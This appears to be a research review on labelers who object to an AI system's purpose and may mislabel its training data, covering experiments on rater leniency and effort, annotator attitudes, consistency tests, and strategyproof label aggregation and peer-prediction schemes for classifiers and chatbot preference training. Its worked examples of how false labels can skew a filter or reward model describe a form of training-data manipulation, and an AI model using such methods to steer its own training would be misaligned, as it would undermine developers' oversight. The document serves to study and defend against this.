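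This explanation is plausible, but it does not fit the pattern across the settings especially well. The gaps were largest for meals and dogs, and smaller for abusive comments and clothing, where a judgment more obviously accuses a person. Vague features may matter more than sympathy, since people can disagree about how much sugar is "high". The researchers also consider that describing facts and judging violations may be different mental tasks. They neither varied the penalty nor asked participants how bad a wrong verdict would be, so the experiment cannot settle the question.

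The researchers also did not measure whether labelers objected to the codes or to using software to enforce them. Most participants presumably had no strong feelings about a fictional rule on fried food, and they were lenient anyway, so lenient answers to a rule question do not show that labelers object to the system. Researchers would need to compare objectors with other labelers on the same question to find out how much leniency objection adds.

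The wording of instructions can also make labelers rate more severely. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compares 60 labelers prompted to draw on their lived experience with 44 who were not. Harm ratings averaged 3.12 in the prompted group and 2.78 in the other. The groups took about the same time, roughly 33 and 35 minutes respectively, so reduced effort probably does not explain the difference. The experiment did not vary what the ratings were for, but it shows why a test of purpose needs to keep the rest of the instructions identical.

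### What models learned from the two sets of labels

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on held-out rule judgments. The models trained on feature answers were less accurate and more likely to classify acceptable items as violations. The average loss of accuracy was as large as that from adding 20 to 40% label noise to the training data or discarding 50 to 95% of the data.

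For comments, the researchers also compared better labels with a better model. Training a small language model on rule judgments instead of feature answers improved its accuracy by 5.5%. Using a larger model with the feature answers improved accuracy by only 2.1%. Results for comments varied a good deal between training runs, so these two figures are less certain than the general finding.

A gap of 10 to 20 points in the labels could do as much damage as 20 to 40% noise, probably because the training data included all 20 answers for each item, so random errors mostly canceled out while the shared lean remained.

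The size of the loss also depends on which labels count as correct. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the rule judgments as the target because they are interested in systems that reproduce human verdicts. A school that wanted to catch every sugary meal might prefer the feature answers. It would then consider the lenient rule judgments faulty, and a model trained on them would miss some of those meals. The noise comparison therefore shows how much the choice of question can matter, but it does not estimate the damage objectors do.

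### Ratings that affect someone's pay

Researchers have spent much longer studying how purpose affects ratings in workplaces, where managers rate their staff. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) combined 22 studies with a total sample of 57,775. Each study compared ratings that would affect pay, promotion or other personnel decisions with ratings used only for research, feedback or training.

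Ratings with consequences averaged 0.32 standard deviations higher than ratings collected for research, after a correction for unreliable measurement. A difference of that size would move an employee from the middle of the research ratings to about their 63rd percentile. The studies varied the stated use of the ratings directly, which Balagopalan and colleagues did not do. However, Jawahar and Williams had no independent record of how well people had performed, so they could measure the average difference but not how many ratings were wrong.

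Managers may inflate ratings because they do not want someone to lose a raise, which resembles quiet leniency in labeling. But Jawahar and Williams also list motives that few labelers share, because labelers do not work with the people whose posts they label. Managers may want to avoid giving bad news in person, motivate a poor performer, or reward a subordinate they like.

These social motives may explain much of the effect, which was 0.41 in real workplaces but only 0.09 in laboratories, and 0.50 among people rating within organizations compared with 0.22 among students. Labelers judge strangers on a screen, as laboratory raters do. Their answers can have real consequences, as managers' ratings do, but each label is only one of many examples the system learns from, so its effect on any particular person is remote. The effect of purpose on labelers therefore seems likely to be closer to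 the laboratory figure, though Jawahar and Williams had only six laboratory studies.

The effect also varied widely around the average. Jawahar and Williams estimated that the true effect would lie between −0.46 and 1.11 in 95% of settings, so consequences could make ratings harsher in some of them. Jawahar and Williams gave every study equal weight because three very large studies accounted for 92% of the sample.

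The format of the rating scale might also matter. The effect was 0.34 on ordinary graphic scales and 0.03 on scales that tie each score to a description of behavior. This difference fits the idea that detailed guidelines leave less room for leniency, but it was not statistically significant, and the second figure comes from only two studies.

### Stuffing envelopes for the other side

Unlike those raters, some participants in *Motivating Agents* (Carpenter and Gong, 2013) were assigned to work for a cause they opposed. During the 2012 US presidential election, the researchers surveyed the politics of 207 Middlebury College students, then randomly assigned them to prepare letters for either Barack Obama's campaign or Mitt Romney's. The students had 15 minutes to address and fill envelopes for real independent voters in Ohio, and could do as much or as little as they liked.

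Matched students, who worked for their preferred side, completed 15.63 letters on average, while mismatched students, who worked for the other side, completed 9.07. Much of this gap came from refusals. Of the 103 mismatched students, 35 completed no letters, compared with one of the 104 matched students. The other mismatched students averaged 13.7 letters. If the 35 had worked at that rate, about 70% of the gap would have disappeared.

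The strength of a student's views also seems to have mattered. In the earlier survey, the researchers asked students how they would divide $100 between themselves and a campaign. Among the mismatched students, those who offered any money to their own candidate completed 31% fewer letters than those who offered none, although this estimate is imprecise.

Some students received a flat $20, and others an extra 50 cents or a dollar per letter. The extra pay raised average output from 6.33 to 11.75 letters among mismatched students, but only from 14.65 to 16.57 among matched ones. Students on the flat rate could refuse without losing pay, as the DataWorks staff could. Crowdworkers usually earn money only for the tasks they complete, so more of them may keep working on a system they dislike, and their labels will go into the data.

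The quality of those labels is harder to predict, because Carpenter and Gong reported only how many letters students completed and did not measure quality separately. A student could have put a wrong address on an opponent's letter while appearing to work normally, much like a labeler who strategically mislabels data.

### An employer's unwelcome opinion

Vanessa Burbano, a management professor at Columbia Business School, measured work quality in *The Demotivating Effects of Communicating a Social-Political Stance*. According to the school, the experiment involved about 780 freelancers on the online platform Upwork. One company hired them to do a task and complete a survey that covered their political views. A seemingly different company then hired the same people. It told some that it supported gender-neutral bathrooms, told others that it opposed them, and told the rest nothing about the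 issue.

The freelancers translated a required text and could translate additional text if they wished. Those who disagreed with the company translated an average of 103 extra words, compared with 272 among those who heard no opinion, according to Ivy Exec, a careers site that republished a Columbia article. The quality of their required work also fell, though neither summary includes the size of the drop. Freelancers who agreed with the company did about the same amount and quality of work as those who heard no opinion.

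Burbano had found a similar effect on quantity in a December 2017 experiment with 863 Mechanical Turk workers, reported in the online appendix to *The Demotivating Effects of Communicating a Social-Political Stance*. The workers entered ten pieces of data for a dollar and could then enter up to 30 more for no extra pay. Some learned that the company would publicly support President Trump's decision to leave the Paris climate agreement, and others that it would denounce the decision. Workers who disagreed with the company entered 6.78 optional items on average, about 35% fewer than the 10.51 in the group that heard no political message. Those who agreed entered 9.90, which was not significantly different from 10.51.

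The journal's reviewers recommended leaving this experiment out of the article because Burbano had told workers the company's opinion before asking for theirs, so some might have adjusted their answers. Burbano surveyed 493 of them again five months later, under a different employer's name, and found little sign that they had. The Upwork experiment avoided this problem because workers gave their opinions first.

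These workers objected to the employer's views, and nothing suggests the translations or data entry would advance those views. Labelers who oppose a system's purpose have a more direct reason to hold back, because their labels help build it. Their reaction could be stronger or take a different form, such as leniency. The Upwork result at least shows that disagreement can affect paid, required work as well as optional extras.

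### Tumor cells, unnamed objects and discarded work

In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) varied what people knew about the purpose of a real labeling task. They hired 2,471 workers in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk. Each image contained 90 cells, and workers had to click as close as possible to the center of each one. They earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 cents for the next, and so on down to 2 cents, and could stop whenever they liked.

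One group learned that they were marking tumor cells to help medical researchers, and the instructional video thanked them. A second group got no explanation and marked "objects of interest". A third group also got no explanation and learned that the researchers would throw their work away.

Among workers who knew about the medical purpose, 80.6% labeled at least one image, compared with 76.2% of those given no explanation. The first group was also more likely to label five or more images (45.6% compared with 37.1%). Accuracy hardly differed. The proportion of cells that workers marked within two pixels of the center was only 0.7 percentage points higher in the group that knew the purpose, a difference that was not statistically significant.

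Workers who were told their labels would be thrown away were 7.2 points less accurate than workers given no explanation, but they did not label significantly fewer images. The lower accuracy may reflect the lack of checking rather than a sense that the work was pointless. Chandler and Kapelner point out that workers who know nobody will check their labels have no reason to be careful. Crowdworkers normally have some reason to be accurate, whatever they think of the task, because they fear having their work rejected. In a survey afterwards, the workers whose labels would be thrown away also didn't rate the task as significantly less meaningful.

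The accuracy figures cover only people who labeled at least one image. Slightly more people dropped out of the group whose work would be discarded, and the researchers suspect that the dropouts would have been less accurate. If so, the true drop in accuracy was larger than measured.

Some workers who were given no purpose inferred one from the pictures, as Kauffman did with the desert tire tracks, but they liked the use they inferred. One assumed the objects were cells and found that "kind of interesting". Another suggested that workers could help pathologists with similar images.

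### From less effort to biased labels

The experiments by Burbano and by Carpenter and Gong show that people do less for an employer or cause they oppose, but not that their work is biased in a particular direction. Lower effort can still bias the labels when the easiest mistake is always the same one. A careless worker in the cell-marking task leaves cells unmarked, so the finished labels show too few. Someone who skims posts for a hate speech filter they dislike may miss veiled abuse and click "not hateful". The labels would then look lenient even if the labeler did not intend to help anyone. Skimming would bias preference data less, provided the two answers appear in random order and the labeler does not rely on a cue such as length.

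The verdicts and job ratings were biased, usually in favor of the person or thing being judged. Objection to a hate speech filter and ordinary reluctance to accuse would therefore both lead labelers to flag fewer posts, which makes the two hard to separate. These results are less relevant to preference data, because choosing between two answers doesn't involve accusing anyone. A labeler who opposes a chatbot might prefer cautious answers, useless answers or no particular kind.

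A direct test could combine parts of these experiments. Like Burbano, researchers could learn people's views through a separate employer before the labeling begins. They could then randomly vary only the stated use of the labels, which is also easy to do with AI models.

The items would need to include both close cases and clear ones with known answers. If objectors became more lenient only on close cases after hearing about the disputed use, that would suggest quiet leniency. One-sided errors on clear cases would suggest strategic mislabeling, especially if the same people labeled similar items correctly for a purpose they accepted. Errors in all directions would suggest that they had stopped trying. The researchers would also have to count the people who left after hearing the purpose. In Carpenter and Gong's experiment, analyzing only the finished letters would have missed a third of the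 students working for the other side.

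## What disagreement in existing datasets reveals and hides

Many datasets contain several people's labels for the same item, so researchers can study who disagrees with whom after the labeling is finished. Some researchers also ask the labelers about their attitudes, and others train models to predict each labeler's answers. This research shows that people's beliefs are related to their labels, but it rarely shows whether a label was sincere.

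### Attitudes and toxicity ratings

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two US studies. In the first, 641 Mechanical Turk workers rated how offensive and how racist they found the same 15 posts: five anti-Black, five in African American English and five containing swearing. The workers then answered questions about their politics, their identity and seven attitudes. The table shows how some of their answers correlated with their ratings of the anti-Black posts.

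| Attitude or trait | Offensiveness rating | Racism rating |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Support for free speech, even if offensive | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |

These relationships are fairly strong. A correlation of −0.47 means that support for free speech accounts for about 22% of the variation in workers' average racism ratings. Correlations for the other posts were weaker, at most 0.09 for African American English and 0.25 for swearing.

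The free speech questions come closest to measuring objection to a hate speech filter. One of the five statements was that platforms should remove offensive posts, and someone who opposes such a filter would probably disagree. The correlation might therefore partly reflect some labelers who saw that a post was racist but gave it a low rating anyway.

However, there are more ordinary explanations. Support for free speech also correlated with racist beliefs (0.57). The published figures imply that holding racist beliefs constant shrinks the correlation between support for free speech and racism ratings from −0.47 to about −0.21. People's views of the posts may also shape their views on removal, since those who see no harm in a post have little reason to want it removed. Sap and colleagues asked for personal opinions of the posts, so a low rating did not break any rule.

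Their second study was more like ordinary dataset work, with 173 workers, 571 posts and six ratings per post. Supporters of free speech again tended to give anti-Black posts lower racism ratings, but the link narrowly missed statistical significance, and support for free speech was not significantly linked to offensiveness ratings. The researchers used only one question per attitude this time, which may have made links harder to detect.

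The same people rated posts in African American English as *more* racist. Someone who wanted to stop a filter from removing speech would presumably rate both kinds of post low, so this pattern suggests that the workers perceived the posts differently. However, the result for African American English did not appear in the first study.

Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of workers who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of workers who scored low (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers describe the comparison as a pilot.

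### Newer ratings of AI safety

Recent datasets cover what chatbots and image generators should refuse to produce. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate the harmfulness of 150 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100, many of them chosen because they were borderline. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children, explained 27.3% of the variation in ratings. The raters' own traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits.

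These percentages are much smaller than the 22% for free speech, but they measure something different. Li and colleagues were explaining individual ratings, which vary widely because the prompts vary. Sap and colleagues first averaged each worker's ratings over five similar posts, which removed most of that variation.

Most of the variation in PluriHarms remains unexplained, and some of it could come from people who object to AI safety filters. The study measured values, empathy and familiarity with AI, among other things, but not opinions on whether chatbots should refuse harmful requests.

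*Whose View of Safety?* (2025) presents 31,980 responses to 1,000 pairs of prompts and AI-generated images, from raters in 30 demographic groups. Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The raters also wrote 5,372 comments, about one for every six responses. Comments like these could show that a rater objects to the project, which a harm score cannot. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) notes that open safety datasets with such detailed ratings are hard to find, so outsiders have few chances to look for these objections.

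### Should disagreement be kept?

Perspectivism is the view that disagreement between labelers is often worth recording. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) describes it as a growing movement to publish individual labels and test models against them instead of against a single correct answer. Suppose ten people label a post that insults a minority, and only the three who belong to that minority find it hateful. A majority vote records "not hateful" and hides that the labelers from that minority disagreed. A model trained on the individual labels could learn that difference.

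According to the same paper, models that account for individual labelers can match or beat models trained on combined labels at detecting hate speech and emotions, and they give more informative estimates of uncertainty.

The main reply is that a product still needs one decision per item. A filter has to remove a post or leave it up, however many opinions the dataset contains. Labelers' personal views may also be irrelevant under a prescriptive guideline. Even Li and colleagues, who criticize dividing prompts into harmful and harmless, accept that the division is practical for filtering extreme content.

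A company can do some of both. It could keep every label, train a model to predict what percentage of people would find a post hateful, and remove the post if the prediction exceeds 40%. Someone would still have to choose the threshold and decide whose judgments to include.

Strategic mislabeling is a problem whether a dataset keeps conflicting labels or settles them by majority vote. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), which argues for keeping variation, assumes that people usually give their best judgments. A strategic mislabeler does not, so a perspectivist dataset would preserve an opinion the labeler does not hold. A majority vote might discard the false label, but it would discard a sincere minority opinion just as readily.

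Survey researchers have long dealt with insincere answers. In their course material *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) list "motivated misreporting" among the known problems of surveys, as when a respondent denies owning a car to avoid a series of questions about it. They ask whether labels show the same problems, and also advise researchers to treat disagreement as signal.

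### Predicting each labeler's answers

A model of individual labelers predicts which label a particular person would give a post, using the post and information about that person, such as an ID number, demographic details or earlier labels.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to build such models. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for one or more of four datasets, and 11 of them tried to predict individual labelers. The overall winner gave a large language model as many of a person's earlier labels as possible, then asked it to label a new item as that person would. In the team's own tests, the earlier labels helped a great deal, but demographic details hardly helped. Another team, using a smaller model, found nationality and ethnicity useful.

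The teams' success depended heavily on the dataset. In one, 506 people had labeled 18,778 social media exchanges in nine languages as ironic or not. The winning team got 28.9% of the individual labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always guessed the most common label. No other team did significantly better than the baseline.

In another dataset, the same four people judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. The best system's error score on this dataset was 0.124, compared with 0.345 for the baseline. The leading systems used the written explanations as well as the labels. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of labelers made the irony data difficult. They also note that every labeler in the tests had appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test how well these models predict new labelers' answers.

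Labelers with unusual opinions seem to be harder to predict. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and found larger errors for labelers who disagreed more with others. Labelers who had labeled fewer items were not significantly harder to predict. Objectors and sincere dissenters whose labels often differ from everyone else's would probably both be hard to predict, so a large error would not distinguish them. Even correctly predicting that someone will pass a post would not explain why they passed it.

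### Two labelers and the same 30 posts

Suppose Ana and Ben each label the same 100 posts for a hate speech filter. All 100 violate the guideline. Both mark the same 70 posts "hateful" and pass the other 30. Ana finds those 30 harmless. Ben recognizes that they violate the guideline, but he opposes the filter and wants it to miss posts like them.

Their labels are identical, so any calculation that uses only the labels must give the same result for both of them. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes this precise:

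$$\frac{P(\text{strategic} \mid \text{labels})}{P(\text{sincere} \mid \text{labels})} = \frac{P(\text{labels} \mid \text{strategic})}{P(\text{labels} \mid \text{sincere})} \times \frac{P(\text{strategic})}{P(\text{sincere})}$$

The last fraction is the odds of strategic mislabeling before the requester sees the labels. The fraction before it compares how likely these labels are under each explanation. If the labels are equally likely under both, that fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. A requester who thought there was a 10% chance that Ben was mislabeling on purpose should still put it at 10% after seeing the labels.

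Statisticians call this an identification problem, because two different explanations fit the data equally well. More posts would help only if Ana and Ben began to label them differently. Even then, the requester could not tell which one was sincere without some idea of which posts a strategic labeler would mislabel.

Chew and colleagues' statistical framework separates what labelers believe the right label is from how reliably they express that belief. Ana's 30 labels reflect an unusual belief, while Ben has an ordinary belief but does not report it. Telling these cases apart requires evidence of belief besides the label. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that different causes can produce the same statistical pattern, and mention labelers who agree because they share a shortcut or had the same training. Objection, which they do not discuss, could create the same difficulty.

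Chew and colleagues applied their framework to data from *VariErr NLI* (2024), in which four people labeled 500 pairs of sentences and gave reasons. Two months later, the same people judged whether each label and its reason made sense, without knowing whose they were. When Chew and colleagues counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus, the error rate varied more between items than between labelers (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30). When they counted a label as an error if the person who gave it later rejected it, the rate varied far more between labelers (1.19) than between items (0.05). Although both analyses used the same original labels, the first suggests that difficult items were the main problem, and the second that differences between people were.

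### Showing people the same item again

The requester could also help rule out carelessness by asking Ana and Ben to label the 100 posts again a few weeks later. Someone who passed 30 posts at random would, on average, pass nine of the same 30 the next time. If Ana and Ben both pass nearly all the posts they passed before, random clicking is not a plausible explanation.

But Ana and Ben would both repeat their answers, Ana because she still finds the posts harmless and Ben because he still opposes the filter. A labeler who used a fixed shortcut, such as looking only for curse words, could also answer consistently.

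Few labelers are as consistent as Ana and Ben. For *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) asked speakers of German and English to label 96 texts as hateful or not, then to label the same texts again at least two weeks later. The 22 people who passed every attention check gave the same answer both times in 74.5% of cases, with individual rates ranging from 20.0% to 91.6%. Coin flips would match about 50% of the time, so the person at 20.0% may have mixed up the two options in one of the rounds.

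In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) found almost the same average self-agreement, 74.2%, when 16 crowdworkers repeated four language tasks after two weeks. The researchers had chosen items that divided earlier labelers, so self-agreement might be higher on ordinary data. They also searched more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how often labelers agreed with themselves. For most datasets, nobody knows how many labels would change if the same people did the work again.

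People's preferences between chatbot answers can also be unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). When their first preference had been slight, they repeated it in 17 of 29 cases (59%). Judgments were steadier in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where labelers rated pairs of answers on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, their ratings changed by 0.21 to 0.33 points on average.

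A labeler can change an answer without having been careless. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled the function of each one, then repeated the whole task twice, with at least five weeks between rounds. The divisions stayed much the same, but agreement on the labels was poor, with kappa between 0.17 and 0.29. The expert had devised the labels, so unfamiliarity cannot explain the changes, and carelessness seems unlikely. The study covers only one person doing an unusually interpretive task.

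*Consistency is Key* proposes diagnosing a dataset by checking both whether labelers agree with one another and whether each labeler gives the same answer when asked again. If labelers disagree with one another but repeat their own answers, the likely cause is a difference in perspective. If they also change their own answers, the items may be ambiguous or the labeling may be poor. To test this, the researchers asked two specialists to classify items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The specialists often disagreed, and their final classifications did not match the patterns of agreement.

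Even if the method worked for ordinary labelers, it would misclassify Ben. His labels differ from other people's and stay the same over time, so he would appear to have a different perspective on the posts.

### Information that could tell Ana and Ben apart

The requester could ask labelers to explain their labels. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that people gave the same label for different reasons in about 13% of its data, so explanations can reveal differences that labels don't show. VariErr NLI also had labelers later review their own and other people's reasons. The reviews showed that apparently legitimate differences of opinion often included mistakes.

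Ana could explain why each of the 30 posts seems harmless to her. Ben would have to admit his objection or invent 30 convincing explanations, which would take much more work than clicking 30 times, though he might still manage it. A reviewer who found an explanation weak couldn't tell whether the writer was insincere or just argued poorly.

Asking labelers whether they oppose the filter would provide some evidence, but Ana might oppose it too, since it would remove posts she considers harmless. Suppose 80% of strategic mislabelers would say they oppose the filter, compared with 40% of sincere labelers who pass the same posts. If Ben said he opposed it, the odds that he is mislabeling on purpose would double, raising the probability from 10% to about 18%. Ben could also lie about his opinion.

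The most informative test would be to change the stated purpose of the labeling. If the requester asked Ana and Ben to label the same posts for a study of how insults change over time, Ana would still pass the 30 posts, but Ben would mark them "hateful" if he had no objection to the study. The test would work only if Ben believed the stated purpose and did not realize that someone would compare his answers.

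The requester would also have to allow for ordinary inconsistency. If people give the same label about 74% of the time when they repeat a task, around eight of the 30 answers would change even if the purpose made no difference. All eight would change from "not hateful" to "hateful", because the requester is looking only at posts that the labeler passed the first time. If Ben changed all 30, inconsistency would be unlikely to explain it, but a labeler who had deliberately passed only two or three of them would be much harder to spot. The requester could estimate how many changes to expect when the purpose stays the same by having other labelers repeat the task for the original filter.

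## Theory: labelers who care what the system will do

The test with a second stated purpose would catch Ben only after he had mislabeled the posts. Economists and computer scientists have mostly worked on preventing false labels instead. They look for strategyproof rules for combining labels. Under such a rule, an honest report gets a labeler a result at least as good as any false report would, whatever the other labelers do.

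### Five scores on a scale from 0 to 10

Suppose five labelers score how harmful a type of post is, and a platform moderates such posts more strictly when the combined score is higher. Their sincere scores are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, and each wants the combined score to be as close as possible to their own. The mean is 5. If the first labeler reports 0 instead of 2, the mean falls to 4.6, which is closer to the 2 they want.

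The others can exaggerate too. Suppose the labelers at 2 and 3 both report 0, those at 6 and 9 both report 10, and the one at 5 reports 5. The mean is 5 again, and no labeler can bring it closer to their sincere score by changing their report. But four of the five scores are false, and the group looks far more divided than it is. With slightly different sincere scores, the exaggeration would also have changed the mean.

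The median, or middle score, removes this temptation. If the first labeler reports 0, the median stays at 5. That labeler can move it only by reporting more than 5, which moves it away from the score the labeler wants. For example, a report of 7 would raise it to 6. The same reasoning applies to the other four, so the median is strategyproof here.

The median has drawbacks, though. If three labelers give a 2 and two give a 9, the median is 2 and the mean is 4.8, so the median doesn't reflect the views of the two who think the posts are very harmful. Also, when labelers score sincerely and their errors follow a bell curve, a large group needs about 57% more labelers for its median to be as precise as a mean.

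The guarantee covers only labelers who want the result to match their sincere score. An objector may think the posts deserve a 9 and still want the platform to leave them alone. If the fifth labeler is such an objector and reports 0, the median drops from 5 to 3 and the mean drops to 3.2, so the median gives no protection. If the labelers at 5 and 6 also object and report 0, objectors form a majority, and the median drops to 0 while the mean drops to 1.

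Most of the theory treats a report as honest if it states what the labeler wants. That suits preference data fairly well, but a requester with a prescriptive guideline wants the labeler to judge whether a post breaks the rules. Ben knows that his 30 posts break the rules and wants the filter to miss them. As long as clicking "not hateful" makes that more likely, he has a reason to click it. The requester would have to ignore his labels or give him some other reason to be truthful.

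### Classifiers learned from interested labelers

*Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2012) studies labelers who want a classifier to agree with their own opinions. In its example, a company asks its managers to mark 1,000 internal emails as work-related or spam so that it can train a filter. The head of research thinks that about 90% of the messages from Sales are unimportant and marks all of them as spam. The head of Sales expects this and marks them all as work-related.

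In their simplest case, a filter must either keep every message or block every message. One manager labels three messages and wants to keep two and block the third. Another labels two and wants to block both. An algorithm that minimizes errors counts three labels for blocking and two for keeping, so it blocks everything and gets two of the first manager's messages wrong. If the first manager falsely marks the third message "keep", there are three labels for keeping and two for blocking, so the filter keeps everything and gets only one of that manager's messages wrong.

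Meir and his coauthors propose finding which filter suits each manager better and counting all of that manager's messages in its favor. The first manager's three messages now count for keeping and the second's two for blocking, so the first manager gets the preferred filter without lying. That filter makes three errors on the honest labels, while the best one would have made two. In general, this rule makes at most three times the minimum number of errors, and no strategyproof rule can guarantee fewer without using chance. Choosing between the two filters with a suitable lottery lowers this limit to twice the minimum on average. The rule also prevents any group from lying in a way that benefits some members without hurting others.

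Real filters can divide messages in many more ways. Meir and colleagues suggest choosing one labeler at random and fitting the filter to that person's labels alone. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's labels count only if that person is chosen, and then they want the labels to be accurate. If all the labelers care about the same items, the expected number of errors is at most about three times the minimum. But if a company's best possible filter would disagree with its labelers on 10% of messages, the filter it gets this way might disagree on 30%, and the company would have paid for many labels it did not use.

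In this work, an "error" is a disagreement with what a labeler wants, because the model has no independent correct answer. The results are therefore more useful to a company that wants to satisfy its managers than to one that wants a policy applied.

### One strategic labeler and a chatbot

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies similar ideas to preference data. In its model, each labeler compares a fixed set of answer pairs and wants the finished chatbot to do well by their own criteria. Each labeler gives their own weights to known features of an answer, and their satisfaction is the weighted sum of those features. The requester wants the highest average satisfaction across labelers.

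One of their examples shows how a false report can benefit a labeler. Suppose the features are caution and detail. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 on caution and 0 on detail. One labeler cares only about caution and the other only about detail. If both are honest, A gives a total satisfaction of 1 and B gives 0.75, so the chatbot learns to give A. But suppose the first labeler pretends to dislike detail as much as they like caution. A then appears to give that labeler no satisfaction, so its total falls to 0.5, below B's 0.75. The chatbot learns to give B instead, and the first labeler's real satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

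The damage can be much greater. In a worst case that Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed for one existing training method, a single strategic labeler reduces average satisfaction from nearly the maximum to nearly zero. The labeler does this by claiming to care intensely about a feature that nobody cares about and only one answer has, and gains only a tiny benefit from the lie. The case assumes that the requester has unlimited comparisons from every labeler and takes the claimed intensity at face value.

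Preventing such lies can also greatly reduce labelers' satisfaction with the result. With $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method will in the worst case achieve at most $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction. Suppose ten labelers each have a different favorite answer, and all of them like an eleventh answer almost as much, so the eleventh is the best choice for the group. But according to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, a strategyproof rule with three or more possible winners must let one voter decide. That voter's favorite satisfies one person instead of ten. Allowing the rule to use chance does not remove the problem.

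Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this limit by assuming that the chatbot can adjust each feature independently of the others. Their algorithm estimates each labeler's weights separately, with a margin of uncertainty, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the chatbot behavior that does best under the least favorable medians within those margins.

If the features are independent, only the sign of each median weight matters. If the median labeler likes caution at all, the chatbot should be as cautious as possible, so a labeler gains nothing by exaggerating how much they like caution. The method would be fully strategyproof if the weights were known exactly. When they are estimated, a labeler may still gain a little by misreporting, but the upper limit on that gain halves when each labeler makes four times as many comparisons.

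Apart from constants and minor factors, the shortfall from the best possible chatbot is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of labelers and $n$ the number of comparisons each one makes. More labelers shrink the first term but increase the second. To double the number of labelers without increasing the second term, the requester needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total.

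The independence assumption is doubtful for chatbots, because a more cautious answer often has to leave out detail. The method also needs a list of features that captures everything labelers care about. The guarantee applies only to individuals, so a group large enough to control the median could still change the result.

### When choosing the worse answer pays

A labeler who clicks on one of two answers cannot say how strongly they prefer it. In the Bradley–Terry model, a stronger preference means choosing the preferred answer more often. Someone with a slight preference for caution might choose the more cautious answer 60% of the time, and could exaggerate that preference by choosing it every time. A labeler who would honestly choose their preferred answer every time cannot exaggerate in this way.

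In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that ordinary preference training is strategyproof when labelers care what the system will do. Their model assumes that the chatbot faces the same mix of choices in use as in training, and that on average it divides its answers as the labelers did. If 70% of labelers prefer one answer, the chatbot gives that answer about 70% of the time.

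Developers usually train a chatbot to give the highest-scoring answer, which can let labelers get an answer they prefer by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes earlier work showing that standard training implicitly uses a Borda count, a voting method that scores an option by how often it beats the others. Suppose three labelers rank three answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. If everyone compares every pair honestly, A wins eight comparisons, B wins seven and C wins none. If the two who favor B falsely say that C is better than A, A drops to six wins and B comes first with seven.

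Under Wojtowicz and colleagues' conditions, that lie would backfire. The chatbot would sometimes have to choose between A and C, and it would give C, the answer the two liars like least, more often. When the chatbot gives only the top-scoring answer, they never see C, so the lie doesn't hurt them.

The strategyproof version involves a loss here too, because it counts only the direction of preferences. If a few people care intensely about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite, it will mostly follow the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the loss has no upper limit in theory. It was limited in their four datasets of real choices (kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers) because preferences did not follow this pattern.

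### Paying labelers to agree with their peers

A requester can also use payment to encourage honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that labelers may be strategic or ideologically motivated, and points to payment schemes that reward truthful answers even when nobody can check them.

The simplest scheme pays two labelers when their answers match. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, illustrates its weakness with a picture of an Iberian lynx. A labeler who recognizes the exact species but doubts that others will is more likely to be paid for writing "lynx". Because the scheme rewards guessing the popular answer, it could lead someone who sees veiled abuse but expects others to miss it to click "not hateful".

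Peer prediction corrects for this by accounting for how common each answer is. In one version, agreement on a rare answer pays more. Suppose 10% of all labels are "hateful", and the requester pays 10 cents when two labelers agree on "hateful" but only 1.1 cents when they agree on "not hateful". A labeler who sees a hateful post may expect only 40% of peers to label it "hateful". An honest label then earns 4 cents on average, and a false one about 0.7 cents. For a harmless post, the labeler might expect 7% of peers to click "hateful", so "not hateful" pays better, at about 1 cent against 0.7. In both cases, the labeler expects to earn more by being honest if the peers are honest too.

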